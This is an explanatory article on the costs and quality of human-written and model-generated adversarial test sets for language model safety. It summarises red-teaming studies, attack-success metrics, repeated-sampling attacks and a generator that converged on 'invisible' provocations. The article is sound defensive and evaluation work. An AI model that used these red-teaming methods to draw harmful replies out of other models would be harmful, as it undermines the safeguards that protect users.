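# Human-written and automatically generated adversarial test sets for language model safety: costs and quality

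## What an adversarial test set is and how to calculate its cost

An adversarial test set is a collection of prompts meant to make a language model behave harmfully or break its rules. Developers use these sets to find where their models' safeguards fail. People can write the prompts, other language models can generate them, or people and models can produce them together. A model drafts a prompt for far less money than a person does, but many drafts are useless, and the useless share varies widely between methods, so the cost per draft is a poor guide to the cost per usable prompt.

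### The parts of a test

Suppose a bookshop instructs its chatbot never to reveal how a detective novel ends. A tester, posing as a customer, writes that she has finished the book and only wants to confirm the murderer's name. Her message is the adversarial prompt, and the chatbot is the target model, meaning the model under test. A judge then decides whether the chatbot's reply counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) or another language model. This reply is easy to judge because it either names the murderer or doesn't. Replies involving hate speech or medical advice are harder to judge, and the judge's errors affect every figure calculated from its decisions.

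The attack success rate is the share of attempts, prompts or scenarios that the judge counts as failures. A later example shows why it matters which of these units a rate uses.

A draft is a usable test if it is valid, is not a near-duplicate of another test and, where the set should contain only known failures, has produced a failure. A prompt that asks the chatbot who wrote the novel is not valid, because any answer obeys the rule. Fifty prompts that differ only in the customer's first name count as one test. The yield is the share of drafts that meet these conditions. Validation means checking that a test measures what its author intended and that its label or verdict is right.

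The same adversarial prompts can be used for training or testing, but they only work as a test set if developers keep them out of training. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) had crowdworkers try to provoke chatbots into offensive replies and collected 5,784 dialogues. They used 5,080 to train classifiers that detect offensive messages, 513 for tuning and 191 as a fixed test set. If they had also trained the classifiers on those 191, a good test score could have meant only that the classifiers had seen the dialogues before.

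Red teaming is the broader activity of attacking a model to see what goes wrong, and it doesn't require a fixed list. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers to attack Anthropic's models, suggested a few topics and otherwise let them converse as they liked. Such work can reveal harms that nobody had thought to list. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who work on Microsoft's red team, insist on distinguishing red teaming from benchmarking for this reason: a benchmark measures "preexisting notions of harm", and a new capability may bring a harm that no existing dataset covers. Free conversation is less suited than a fixed list to replication and comparison. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier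 Model Forum, an industry body, describes benchmark evaluations as replicable and comparable over time and across models.

A static test set is a fixed list of prompts that developers reuse on successive models. In adaptive testing, the tester writes new prompts in response to the target model's latest output. In practice, people use the terms more loosely. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported from the DEF CON hacking conference that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for nearly any adversarial testing by prompt. Red teaming also often produces a test set, since the transcripts of one exercise can become the fixed list for the next.

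### Three ways of making a set

*FORTRESS* (2025) is a human-written set covering risks to national security and public safety. Its public part contains 500 adversarial prompts. Expert red teamers worked with models from several leading laboratories during curation but wrote every final prompt themselves. Each adversarial prompt has a harmless counterpart, to catch models that refuse too much, and experts also wrote four to seven questions per prompt for the judge to apply. Writing a test can therefore involve much more than writing one message.

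A language model, called the generator, writes the prompts in an automatically generated test set. *AutoRed* (2025) describes a system that does this and two fixed sets it produced, with 820 and 6,342 prompts.

In a hybrid pipeline, people and models share the work of writing, selecting or checking prompts. Often people supply seed prompts, and a generator makes variants of them. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) cites a project that used a Llama model to expand a small expert-written set of instructions about cyberattacks to 1,000 prompts.

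Their review of 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024 gives a rough idea of how common each method is. People, mostly the researchers, wrote 70 of the datasets by hand. Another 26 consist of human-written templates that a program fills in. Language models generated 21 of the 102 datasets released since the start of 2023 entirely. These counts include tests of bias and moral values as well as adversarial prompts, so they describe safety testing as a whole.

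Crowdsourcing came before automatic generation largely because programs were bad at writing adversarial text. Researchers could compute inputs that misled image classifiers by altering a picture slightly. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues pointed out in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019) that a small edit to a sentence can change its meaning a lot, and that a person will notice the change where a weaker model will not. They hired crowdworkers as "breakers" to write offensive messages that an offensive-language classifier would miss. In a sample of 100 of the breakers' first-round messages, none contained profanity, compared with 13% of messages from workers who had no classifier to beat, and 19% used figurative language, compared with 11%.

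However, writers had to be paid for each additional prompt. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) say they used a model to write tests because human annotation was expensive, which limited the number and variety of tests. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the growing number of products at Microsoft made fully manual testing impractical.

### The cost of a usable test

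To compare the routes on equal terms, one has to charge the cost of all the drafts to the ones worth keeping:

**cost per usable test = (F/n + a + q + v) / y**

*F* is the cost of set-up, such as writing instructions for workers or building a generator, and *n* is the number of drafts that share it. Drafting one prompt costs *a*. Running it on the target model and judging the reply costs *q*. Human checking costs an average of *v* per draft, counting drafts that no person looks at. The yield is *y*.

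The figures in the following table are invented.

| | Human route | Generated route |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up cost, *F* | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Number drafted, *n* | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Set-up per draft, *F/n* | $1.00 | $0.10 |
| Drafting, running and judging, *a + q* | $1.70 + $0.01 | $0.01 together |
| Human checking per draft, *v* | $0.50 | $0.02 |
| Total per draft | $3.21 | $0.13 |
| Yield, *y* | 0.5 | 0.02 |
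| Usable tests | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| **Cost per usable test** | **$6.42** | **$6.50** |

A generated draft costs about a twenty-fifth as much as a human-written one, but a usable generated test costs slightly more than a usable human-written one because 98 of every 100 generated drafts are discarded. If a better generator or a weaker target raised the yield from 0.02 to 0.10, the cost of a usable generated test would fall to $1.30. The two methods cost the same at a generated yield of about 2%, which is the cost of a generated draft ($0.13) divided by the cost of a usable human-written test ($6.42).

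The invented values are realistic in scale. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations, or $1.50 to $1.90 per conversation. The yield was 3.7% in the simplest experiment by Perez and colleagues, who generated half a million questions and used a classifier to count how many drew an offensive reply.

The number of drafts and the cost of human checking can also overturn the result. If *n* is 10,000 instead of 100,000, set-up costs $1 per generated draft and a usable test costs $51.50, so generation saves money only in bulk. The average checking cost of $0.02 per draft assumes that people check very few drafts. At $0.50 per check, as on the human route, the budget covers 4,000 checks among 100,000 drafts, and an automatic filter has to choose which 4,000. If people checked every draft, *v* would be $0.50 and a usable test would cost $30.50. The figure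 of $1.30 also assumes too little checking. A yield of 0.10 means 10,000 usable tests, more than twice as many as people could check on that budget. Checking each of them once raises *v* to at least $0.05 and the cost of a usable test to at least $1.60.

In published accounts of automated testing, *q* tends to be the large item. *AutoRISE* (2026) reports spending $115.85 on two runs of an automated red-teaming system, all in fees for calling commercial models. Judging accounted for 54% to 72% of each run's spending because three judge models scored every sample, while the cost of generating the prompts was negligible. There was no human annotation, so *v* was zero, and the total excludes the researchers' own time. Once the system had found its attacks, trying them on another model cost only $1 to $3. Reusing attacks in this way spreads *F* over several target models and lowers each model's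 share, though a prompt that was usable against one model may fail against the next.

Running each prompt more than once also raises *q*. A language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed on the next try. CSET describes a 2024 DEF CON contest whose participants had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce a bad reply, which takes many runs per prompt.

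Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues (2021) had already measured, in the field of question answering, both the time to write a question and the time to get a usable one. In *Models in the Loop*, they asked crowdworkers to write questions about Wikipedia passages, had other workers check every question, and counted the valid ones that a question-answering model got wrong. One group simply wrote questions, at a median of 57.2 seconds each. Another group wrote against the live model, with a bonus for beating it, and took 61.5 seconds. Only 0.63% of the first group's questions were valid and fooled the model, compared with 1.86% of the second group's. Each validated model-fooling question took 11,537 seconds (over three hours) with the plain method and 4,863 seconds, less than half as long, with the adversarial one.

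These yields depend as much on the target model as on the writers. In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021), where people asked a model questions about pictures, annotators needed about five tries and four minutes to find a question that fooled it. The formula for one target model or kind of task therefore cannot simply use a yield measured on another.

### Finding failures and estimating how often they occur

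The yield also depends on what the set is for. A developer looking for failures to fix needs prompts that make the target model fail, so money spent on a draft that the model handles correctly is wasted. Even one valid failure is useful for this purpose. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this use of red teaming an "existence proof", which shows that a behaviour can occur but not how often.

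To measure how often a model fails, a developer also needs the unsuccessful prompts, because they make up most of the denominator. In the invented example, 100,000 generated drafts contain 2,000 usable failures, a rate of about 2%. If the developer keeps only those 2,000 and runs them again on the same model, the attack success rate will be close to 100% only because of the selection.

When the goal is to estimate a failure rate, a draft is usable if it is valid and distinct, whatever the target model replies. Suppose that 90% of drafts from each route meet that standard. A usable human-written test then costs $3.57 and a generated one $0.14, a difference of about 25 times, even though the two sets cost about the same per failure found. The 90% figure is too generous for the generator if its output is repetitive, and repetition harms an estimate more than the loss of a few drafts would suggest.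 If the true failure rate is 2%, 95 in 100 samples of 1,000 independent prompts would give a rate within about 0.9 percentage points of it. A sample made up of 100 prompts in ten versions each would give a much less precise estimate.

A rate also has to refer to a specific population. Chouldechova and colleagues treat the attack success rate as an estimate of a probability, and argue that it has a clear meaning only when testers specify what counts as success, which distribution of harmful requests the prompts represent, and under what conditions the attack takes place. NIST, the American standards institute, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the larger population of similar questions. The 2% above applies only to one generator's output. It would describe how often the chatbot fails with real customers only if the generator wrote as customers do, and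 generators tuned to find failures don't. Perez and colleagues accept the same limit when no test produces harm, treating that result as evidence of low risk only on the distribution of tested cases.

A success rate per prompt differs from a success rate per attempt because it grows with the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison of two automated attack methods on one Llama 2 model, with success rates of 89% and 31%. The method with the 89% rate had 392 replies to each request, from which a scoring model picked the most promising for the judge, while the other method had one. If a prompt produces a failure with probability *p* on each run, the chance of at least one failure in *k* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 98% when *p* is 1% and *k* is 392. They also ran their own experiment on a smaller Llama 2 model with the randomness of its replies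 turned up. They gave it plain requests 50 times each, with no attack method, and 83% of the requests led to at least one failure.

The formula also shows that a prompt counted as unsuccessful may still succeed if it is run again. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that repeated sampling eventually produced a harmful reply to significantly more queries, so for many prompts the probability of harm is small but not zero. Such small probabilities matter when a system has very many users, but they are prohibitively expensive to measure by ordinary testing. At one cent per run, observing a single failure that occurs once in ten million replies would cost $100,000 on average.

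*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) reduces the sampling needed to estimate how often a model gives a rare reply to a fixed prompt. The researchers alter a copy of the model so that the rare reply becomes common, sample from the copy, and weight each result by how much less likely the original model was to produce it. For events rarer than one in ten million, in the setting where they could best verify the answers, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The largest model they tested had about 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates also takes a lot of sampling. Estimating a failure rate across prompts still requires someone to specify which prompts count. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) defines failure probability over a specified distribution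 of inputs, and a list of prompts that testers kept because they caused failures does not provide such a distribution.

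## Paying people to write adversarial prompts

Anthropic's red-teaming project shows what the money is spent on when people write the prompts. Ganguli and colleagues ran it from November 2021 to June 2022 and published 38,961 attacks, along with their instructions, pay rates and doubts. Each attack is a conversation in which a worker tried to get a harmful reply from a chatbot. The target models are long out of date, but how workers responded to the pay and instructions doesn't depend on those models.

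### From recruitment to review

The team found 307 of its 324 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and the other 17 on Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. All were in the United States. Of the 115 who filled in a demographic survey, about two thirds had a college degree, twice the national share, and none was under 25. The team did not know whether any of them had specialist knowledge of subjects such as chemistry or weapons.

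The researchers asked workers to make an AI assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", and to be creative, keep each conversation to a single topic and avoid obvious profanity. Before each conversation, the worker typed a short description of the plan. The instructions did not define harm, because the researchers considered it too subjective and preferred to let the workers decide what counted as harmful.

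The interface then connected the worker to one of twelve target models without revealing which. The models came in three sizes, each with a plain version and three versions with different safeguards. After every message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful, which gave twice as many chances to catch a failure as a single reply would. Anthropic also used these choices to train a model that scores how harmless a reply is. That training needed a lot of data from a single target model, which received 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks. Anthropic was therefore paying for training data as well as tests, so counting the full amount as the cost of the tests overstates it.

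The instructions asked for four exchanges, and most conversations had between one and four. After each conversation, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). The ratings clustered at both ends of the scale, and by this measure about 35% of attacks succeeded. Each paid task consisted of five conversations, usually on different topics.

After the collection was complete, freelancers from Upwork reviewed a random sample of 1,000 attacks. Three reviewers read each transcript, rated the attack's success on the same scale and tagged its topic. They often disagreed. The team measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and about 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. It was 0.32 for the attack's author and the three reviewers together, and 0.49 when the team reduced the five-point scale to success or failure. Leaving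 out the author's own rating raised the second figure to 0.55. The 35% success rate is an average of the writers' ratings of their own attacks, which are the only human ratings for the 97% of attacks outside the sample.

### What 38,961 attacks cost

An attack written by a Mechanical Turk worker cost $1.50 to $1.90, a fifth of the fee for one task. Workers could finish at least two tasks an hour and so earn at least $15 to $19, at a time when California's minimum wage was $15 an hour. Upwork freelancers were paid $20 an hour, which would have come to $2 per attack at the same pace of ten conversations an hour.

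If every attack had been paid at the Mechanical Turk rate, the writers would have earned between $58,000 and $74,000 in total. Ganguli and colleagues estimate that the crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, and they say that engineering time and the cost of training and running the models raise this at least tenfold. The table shows these totals divided by the number of attacks, and then by the roughly 13,600 attacks that their writers considered successful.

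| Basis | Total | Per attack | Per self-rated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers' pay at $1.50 per attack | $58,000 | $1.50 | $4.29 |
| Writers' pay at $1.90 per attack | $74,000 | $1.90 | $5.43 |
| Team's estimate, crowdworkers only | at least $60,000 | $1.54 | $4.40 |
| Team's estimate with engineering and computing | at least $600,000 | $15.40 | $44.00 |

The first two rows leave out the platforms' fees, staff time spent designing the interface and instructions, and all checking. The last row covers most of this but also includes the cost of training models, which a developer testing a finished product has already paid. The cost of an attack used only as a test therefore lies between the first two rows and the last. The writers' pay was a small part of the project's budget, at most about a tenth if the team's estimate is right.

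Checking every attack could have doubled the wage bill. At $20 an hour, a reviewer earns 33 cents a minute. If reading and rating a transcript takes two minutes (an assumed figure), three reviewers cost $2 per attack, which is more than the writer earned. Reviewing all 38,961 attacks this way would have cost about $78,000, and the team reviewed 1,000 of them.

Crowdworkers also can't always judge the answers to their own prompts. Some asked for instructions for making weapons or drugs, and the researchers were not sure these workers could tell a dangerous answer from a useless one. One remedy the researchers propose is to bring in outside organisations with the relevant expertise. Experts cost more per hour and may take much longer over each test. Suppose an expert charges $150 an hour and needs an hour to write each test, including its harmless counterpart and the judge's questions. At these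 invented rates, the 500 public tests in *FORTRESS* would cost $75,000, about what Anthropic's entire crowd cost.

### Who bears the cost of failed attempts

Anthropic paid for every conversation, including the majority that workers rated as failures. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme that pays only for accepted prompts. The team needed adversarial prompts to train a generator and collected some through public crowdsourcing platforms. Users wrote prompts following specified methods of attack, and an attack counted as successful if any of three screening models flagged the prompt as harmful. Administrators then reviewed the prompt's quality and paid the writer 2 Chinese yuan, about 28 US cents, if it passed. A final automatic validity check followed payment, so some of the paid prompts might have been unusable.

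Under such a scheme, the developer spends some screening and administrative time on a rejected prompt but pays no fee, and the writer is not paid for the time spent writing it. Someone who spends four minutes on each prompt and gets one in three accepted earns 10 yuan ($1.40) an hour. If stricter screening lowers the acceptance rate, the writer earns less per hour, but the developer pays the same fee per accepted prompt. The 28 cents per accepted prompt is not directly comparable with Anthropic's $1.50, which paid for a whole conversation at American wages, whether or not it was successful.

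Paying by result also gives writers a reason to write whatever passes the screening. In the scheme that Diao and colleagues describe, the safest way to get paid is to write prompts that the screening models already recognise as harmful. Such prompts are less useful for finding what models miss.

Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, distinguish red teamers by how they are paid, what expertise they need and how closely they are tied to the organiser. Companies employ or contract specialists, such as security analysts and doctors, for high-stakes evaluations. Outsourcing firms supply contractors, who follow structured guidelines and are paid by the hour or by the task. Crowdworkers are paid by the task, and volunteers, such as those at the 2023 DEF CON public challenge, are unpaid. Prize competitions put even more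 of the risk on the tester than payment by accepted prompt does, because an entrant who wins nothing has worked for free. The organiser fixes the prize money in advance but still has to check the entries, which costs more when there are many.

### What the pay and the instructions did to the prompts

Anthropic's crowd of human writers was less varied than its size suggests. About 50 workers wrote some 80% of the attacks, or around 620 each, while the other 270 or so averaged fewer than 30. Ganguli and colleagues also found that some workers were much better than others at getting harmful replies. They found no significant effect from the most prolific or most skilled workers on their comparison of the target models, but that result doesn't show that the prompts were diverse.

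Limiting the number of attacks per person would have spread the writing more evenly, but the team would have had to recruit and instruct many more people to reach 38,961 attacks. With a limit of 150 each, the 50 most prolific workers could have contributed no more than 7,500 attacks, and the whole crowd at most about 15,000.

Some workers also wrote a template with blanks and submitted it repeatedly with different words filled in. Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to Mechanical Turk paying by the task, which lets workers earn more by finishing faster. According to the dataset's documentation, many of these attacks are redundant. The $4 to $5 per self-rated success in the table therefore underestimates the cost of a distinct success. The team did not count the duplicates, so the size of the underestimate is unknown.

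The 324 crowdworkers, who had open-ended instructions, also missed some kinds of attack. The target models had been trained partly on computer code, but the researchers saw no attack that tried to exploit this. When the researchers, a small group familiar with the models, attacked them informally, they found a successful class of attack that was missing from the dataset they released.

Anthropic also released a collection of conversations for training models to be harmless, in which workers provoked a model and then marked the less harmful of two replies. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited this collection in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, sorting the workers' prompts into ten groups by similarity of meaning. Nine groups had recognisable themes, such as theft, drugs, privacy or racist language. The auditors labelled the tenth "irrelevant" because its prompts were not necessarily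 adversarial. One worker, for example, asked whether time only flows forward. Elsewhere in the data, one worker asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup, while others asked about violent crimes. The data carry no labels for severity, so a test based on them would give these prompts equal weight.

The audit doesn't report what share of the prompts were harmless, and the "irrelevant" group is at best a rough guide to it. One example in that group is a pun on a Hispanic accent, which a tester may well have meant as a provocation. The audit does show that people paid to write adversarial prompts don't always do so, and that human-written sets need validation too.

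Chehbouni and colleagues also read about 4,200 of the replies that workers had marked as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were unhelpful, for example because the model had failed to understand the question, and 43.7% were harmful. The workers may still have chosen correctly, because they had to pick one of two replies and often both were harmful. But the preferred replies are mostly bad examples, whether they are used as models of correct behaviour or as labels for training a judge. When the auditors relabelled 400 conversations, the totals in each category barely changed, but agreement on individual conversations was only moderate.

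The crowd's choice of topics reflected its ideas about what is offensive. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the provocations than in a companion set of ordinary requests for help, where "old", "young" and "American" were more common. In the auditors' experiments, training on the combined data led models to refuse safe questions about some groups more often than about others. A test set with the same imbalance would thoroughly test how a model treats some groups but barely cover others.

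*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, examines how far instructions are responsible for what testers produce. It reviewed 38 exercises with human testers and 190 automated methods, and identified thirteen ways the instructions and conditions differed. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some organisers accepted anyone, while others wanted licensed professionals. Incentives included fixed pay, prizes and appeals to people's wish to make AI safer. Anthropic's instructions asked for bad behaviour in general without defining it, whereas Meta's instructions for an earlier chatbot project listed and defined categories of harm.

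They then tested the effect of such differences by simulation. They took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for people, including sets from Anthropic, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions. A language model rewrote each set to ask for one of three types of harm (physical, psychological or to a person's autonomy) at three levels of precision, from the general type down to one specific harm, which produced 45 versions. A second model wrote 100 prompts for each version, an automatic procedure refined them against five target models, and a judge model scored the resulting 22,500 attacks.

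A larger share of attacks succeeded when the instructions named the harm very broadly or very specifically than when they used a middle level of detail. Short and long instructions also had higher success rates than medium-length ones. Success rates were higher for instructions with examples and lower for those that defined harm explicitly. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the test with a frontier model as both attacker and target. They conclude that the coverage of risks is "a design decision rather than a discovery", since an exercise is unlikely to find harms that its instructions steer testers away from.

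The simulation shows how models, rather than human testers, respond to instructions meant for people. People may respond differently because they get bored, look for shortcuts and ask the organisers to clarify. The findings about length, examples and definitions are weaker than the finding about precision, because the researchers varied only the type and precision of the harm themselves. The other features came with the five original texts. If Meta's instructions contain definitions and also differ from Anthropic's in many other ways, five texts are too few to show which difference mattered.

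In their audit, Chehbouni and colleagues blame the lack of a definition for some of the odd prompts in Anthropic's data, which suggests that organisers should supply one. But in the simulation by Feffer and colleagues, definitions were associated with fewer successful attacks. The two findings are compatible, because an attack can succeed at something the organiser never wanted to test. A definition may rule out easy successes of that kind, which would lower the success rate but raise the share of valid tests. It may also discourage testers from trying anything it doesn't mention. An organiser can find out which is happening by giving two versions of the instructions to small groups and comparing the number of valid, distinct failures per hour. At Mechanical Turk rates, 200 trial conversations cost $300 to $380, far less than collecting 39,000 with the wrong instructions.

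### Distress and the cost of preventing it

Writing abusive prompts for hours and reading the model's replies can harm workers. Before starting, Anthropic's researchers interviewed professionals who had worked at large technology companies to protect people from harmful content. They then warned workers about what they might see, told them to choose only topics they could tolerate, and recommended breaks, walks and time limits. Reviewers, who read conversations written by others, could also preview each transcript and skip it. They shared a chat channel with the research staff, who were in touch every day.

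The professionals had also recommended paying for time instead of setting quotas, because pressure to produce adds to the stress of the material. The reviewers received an hourly wage, but most of the attack writers worked on Mechanical Turk, where they earned money per conversation and lost income if they followed the advice to go for a walk. Paid breaks shift this cost to the developer. At a wage of $20 an hour, with ten minutes of paid rest in every hour, an hour of actual writing costs $24. Staff time for previews, support and surveys is an additional cost.

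Ganguli and colleagues report that workers enjoyed the task and felt no significant negative emotions, but the ratings they publish come from the reviewers. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very), the average was 0.31 for "upset", 0.24 for "afraid" and 1.73 for "attentive", and some reviewers wrote that the work was fun. The 49 responses came from a pool of 15 people, all of whom had volunteered to answer. The reviewers were also the workers with hourly pay, the option to skip and daily contact with researchers. There is much less evidence about the roughly 300 people on Mechanical Turk, and none about how anyone felt months later.

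Zhang and colleagues are more worried, citing distress from harmful content, fatigue from writing one attack after another, and the burden on workers from marginalised groups when organisers expect them to draw on their own experience of abuse. Their article is a commentary and contains no new measurements of red teamers. Its main evidence is the history of content moderation, in which social media companies pushed moderators to work faster without more support, then faced high turnover and class-action lawsuits. The parallel is closer for contractors who attack models full time than for someone who spends an evening on Mechanical Turk with a free choice of topic. A company that employs full-time testers would therefore be unwise to rely on the findings from Anthropic's project.

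Letting workers choose their own topics helps protect them, but it can leave some subjects with few tests. In the reviewed sample from Anthropic's project, attacks about child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and terrorism were among the less common. The workers may have avoided these subjects because they were distressing, or may not have thought of them. Either way, a developer who needs tests on these subjects has to ask particular people to write them, and those people will need more support than a warning at the top of a web page.

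One argument for automating this work is that it spares people from doing it, but Zhang and colleagues warn that automation can also add to their load. In content moderation, automatic filters wrongly flag acceptable posts, which moderators then have to review. Safety testing could have a similar problem if a few people have to read thousands of generated drafts. Zhang and colleagues suggest using automation to support testers instead, for instance by generating variants of expert-written prompts or by introducing new staff to harmful material gradually, starting with the mildest.

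## Generating tests with a model

When a model writes the prompts, the developer pays for computing and engineering instead of writers' wages. Perez and colleagues at DeepMind published the basic method in 2022. Their models are long out of date, but later systems follow the same outline, and the 2022 experiments show what a developer gives up for a higher success rate.

### The loop and four ways of running it

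In this method, a generator writes a question, the target model answers it, and a classifier estimates the probability that the answer is offensive. An estimate of 50% or more counts as a failure. Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, was both the generator and the target. As the target, it was instructed to be a polite chatbot. The classifier was a much smaller version of Gopher trained on crowdworkers' conversations with chatbots.

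The simplest way to generate questions is zero-shot prompting, which gives the generator an instruction but no examples. The team gave Gopher the heading of a list of questions to ask someone and let it continue the list until they had 500,000 different questions. The classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

In few-shot prompting, the team added five of the earlier questions to the generator's instructions as examples before each new question. They were chosen at random, but with a preference for those that had drawn offensive replies. The chance of choosing a question was proportional to e^(*r*/*T*), where *r* is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply was offensive and *T* is a setting called the temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, a question with an estimate of 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to be chosen as one with an estimate of 0.1, while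 at a temperature of 1 it would be only about twice as likely. At the lower temperature, 7.7% of replies were offensive.

In supervised fine-tuning, the team trained the generator on the questions that had drawn offensive replies. They made only one pass through the examples, to keep the output varied, and the rate of offensive replies rose slightly, to 8.7%.

The fourth method is reinforcement learning. The generator writes a question, receives a reward that depends on the reply, and adjusts so as to earn more. The reward was −log(1 − *r*), which is 0.7 when the classifier is undecided and 4.6 when it is 99% sure that the reply is offensive. Training of this kind tends to end with the generator repeating a single question that pays well. Perez and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the starting point, which was the fine-tuned generator. Training minimises a combined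 loss:

**loss = (1 − α) × L + α × KL(*p* ‖ *p*₀)**

*L* is the reinforcement-learning loss, which pushes the generator towards questions with higher rewards. The second term compares *p*, the generator's current probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word), with *p*₀, the starting model's probabilities. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(*p*/*p*₀) over the tokens that the current generator would produce. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The weight α balances the two terms, so that only the reward affects training when α is 0, and training leaves the generator unchanged when α is 1.

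Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.3 raised the share of offensive replies from 13.9% to 42.3%, but it also made the questions much less varied. At 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the generator had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. This convergence on a few repeated patterns is called mode collapse.

The collapse onto questions containing "invisible" makes reinforcement learning look more efficient than it was. Per 1,000 questions, it produced 423 offensive replies, compared with 37 for zero-shot prompting. If questions with "invisible" succeeded as often as the others, only about 93 of the 423 replies came from questions without it. That is still more than twice the zero-shot figure, but the comparison leaves out any other repetition and the computing needed for training, which used 128 of Google's specialised TPU machines for an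 unreported length of time.

### How the questions compared with human ones

Perez and colleagues also ran 2,598 human-written questions through the same target and classifier. These were opening messages from the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue set, a collection of crowdworkers' conversations that Xu and colleagues gathered. In the table, Self-BLEU measures how much wording the questions share, so a lower figure means more variety.

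| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Offensive questions | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 2.3% | 42.3 |
| Few-shot, temperature 0.1 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 44.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 9.0% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 13.5% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 19.5% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 18.9% | 84.4 |
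| Small generator, few-shot, temperature 0.001 | 13.4% | 36.1% | 33.7 |
| People | 11.7% | 35.6% | 48.5 |

With the large generator, no method produced questions that were both more difficult and more varied than the human ones. Zero-shot and few-shot questions were more varied but drew fewer offensive replies. Reinforcement learning produced less varied questions that drew more offensive replies, though at α = 0.4 it came close to the human questions on both measures.

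The small generator, a 7-billion-parameter version of Gopher, beat them on both the rate of offensive replies and the variety of questions. This result can't be attributed to size alone, because the team never ran the large generator at a temperature that low. But when both ran at a temperature of 0.1, the small one again drew offensive replies more often (9.8% versus 7.7%) and asked more varied questions. If computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, the small generator also needed about one-fortieth as much.

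People relied much more on open provocation than the large generator did. About 36% of their questions were themselves offensive, compared with between 2.3% and 19.5% of the large generator's. The small generator's best result had the same weakness as the human questions, with 36.1% offensive. These percentages needed correcting because the classifier tended to label any opening message offensive. In its training data, a person always spoke first and was usually the ruder party. To cancel the effect, the team put a greeting before each question, which reduced the share of generated questions flagged as offensive by a factor of 3.5.

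The comparison was somewhat unfair to the human writers. They had written their questions to provoke other chatbots, while every generated set except the zero-shot one drew on this target's replies. They were also opening a conversation and could save their real provocation for later. But 37 of the 100 generated phrases most strongly linked to offensive replies never appeared in the human set. Some of that gap is due to scale, since there were half a million generated questions and only a few thousand human conversations.

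Researchers could change the subject of a generated test set by writing a new instruction, which took a few minutes, whereas a human project would have had to brief its writers again. To see whether a chatbot gave out contact details, Perez and colleagues generated 100,000 questions asking for a phone number and searched the replies for digits in the right pattern. They found numbers in 3,206 replies, and 479 of the distinct numbers also appeared in the chatbot's training data. Judging the replies added almost nothing to the cost because a simple pattern search could find phone numbers, but few other harms are as easy to recognise.

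### Later generators

Later systems try to get more successes without the repetition. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) used an evolutionary search over a grid of ten kinds of risk and ten styles of attack. Each of the 100 cells holds the best prompt found so far for that combination. In each round, a model rewrites a prompt from one cell to suit another. The target model answers it, and a judge model compares the reply with the one that the second cell's current prompt produced. If the new reply is more harmful, the new prompt replaces the current one. After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the prompts in the grid successful against two of Meta's Llama models.

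This takes a lot of computing for 100 prompts. Samvelyan and colleagues usually processed 16 prompts per round, and each prompt needs two calls to the rewriting model, one to the target and four to the judge. A full run makes up to 224,000 calls, or 2,240 for each prompt in the finished grid. It took about two days on a cluster where the team had between 128 and 256 high-end graphics processors (GPUs). They suggest also saving prompts from earlier stages of the search, which could make the set ten times larger with little extra computing.

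*AutoRed* varies the prompts by giving the generator a different persona each time, such as an engineer or a pet owner. With personas, 373 of 100,000 drafts reached the acceptance score, compared with 26 of 100,000 without them. To reduce calls to the target models, *AutoRed* also trains a verifier to predict from the prompt alone how many of six small models will fail. The training data came from running 50,000 prompts against all six models and having a judge score the 300,000 replies. One call to the verifier then replaces six replies and six judgements, so it must screen another 50,000 drafts to save as many replies as its training used. When it predicted that more than three of the six models would fail on a prompt, it was right 68% of the time.

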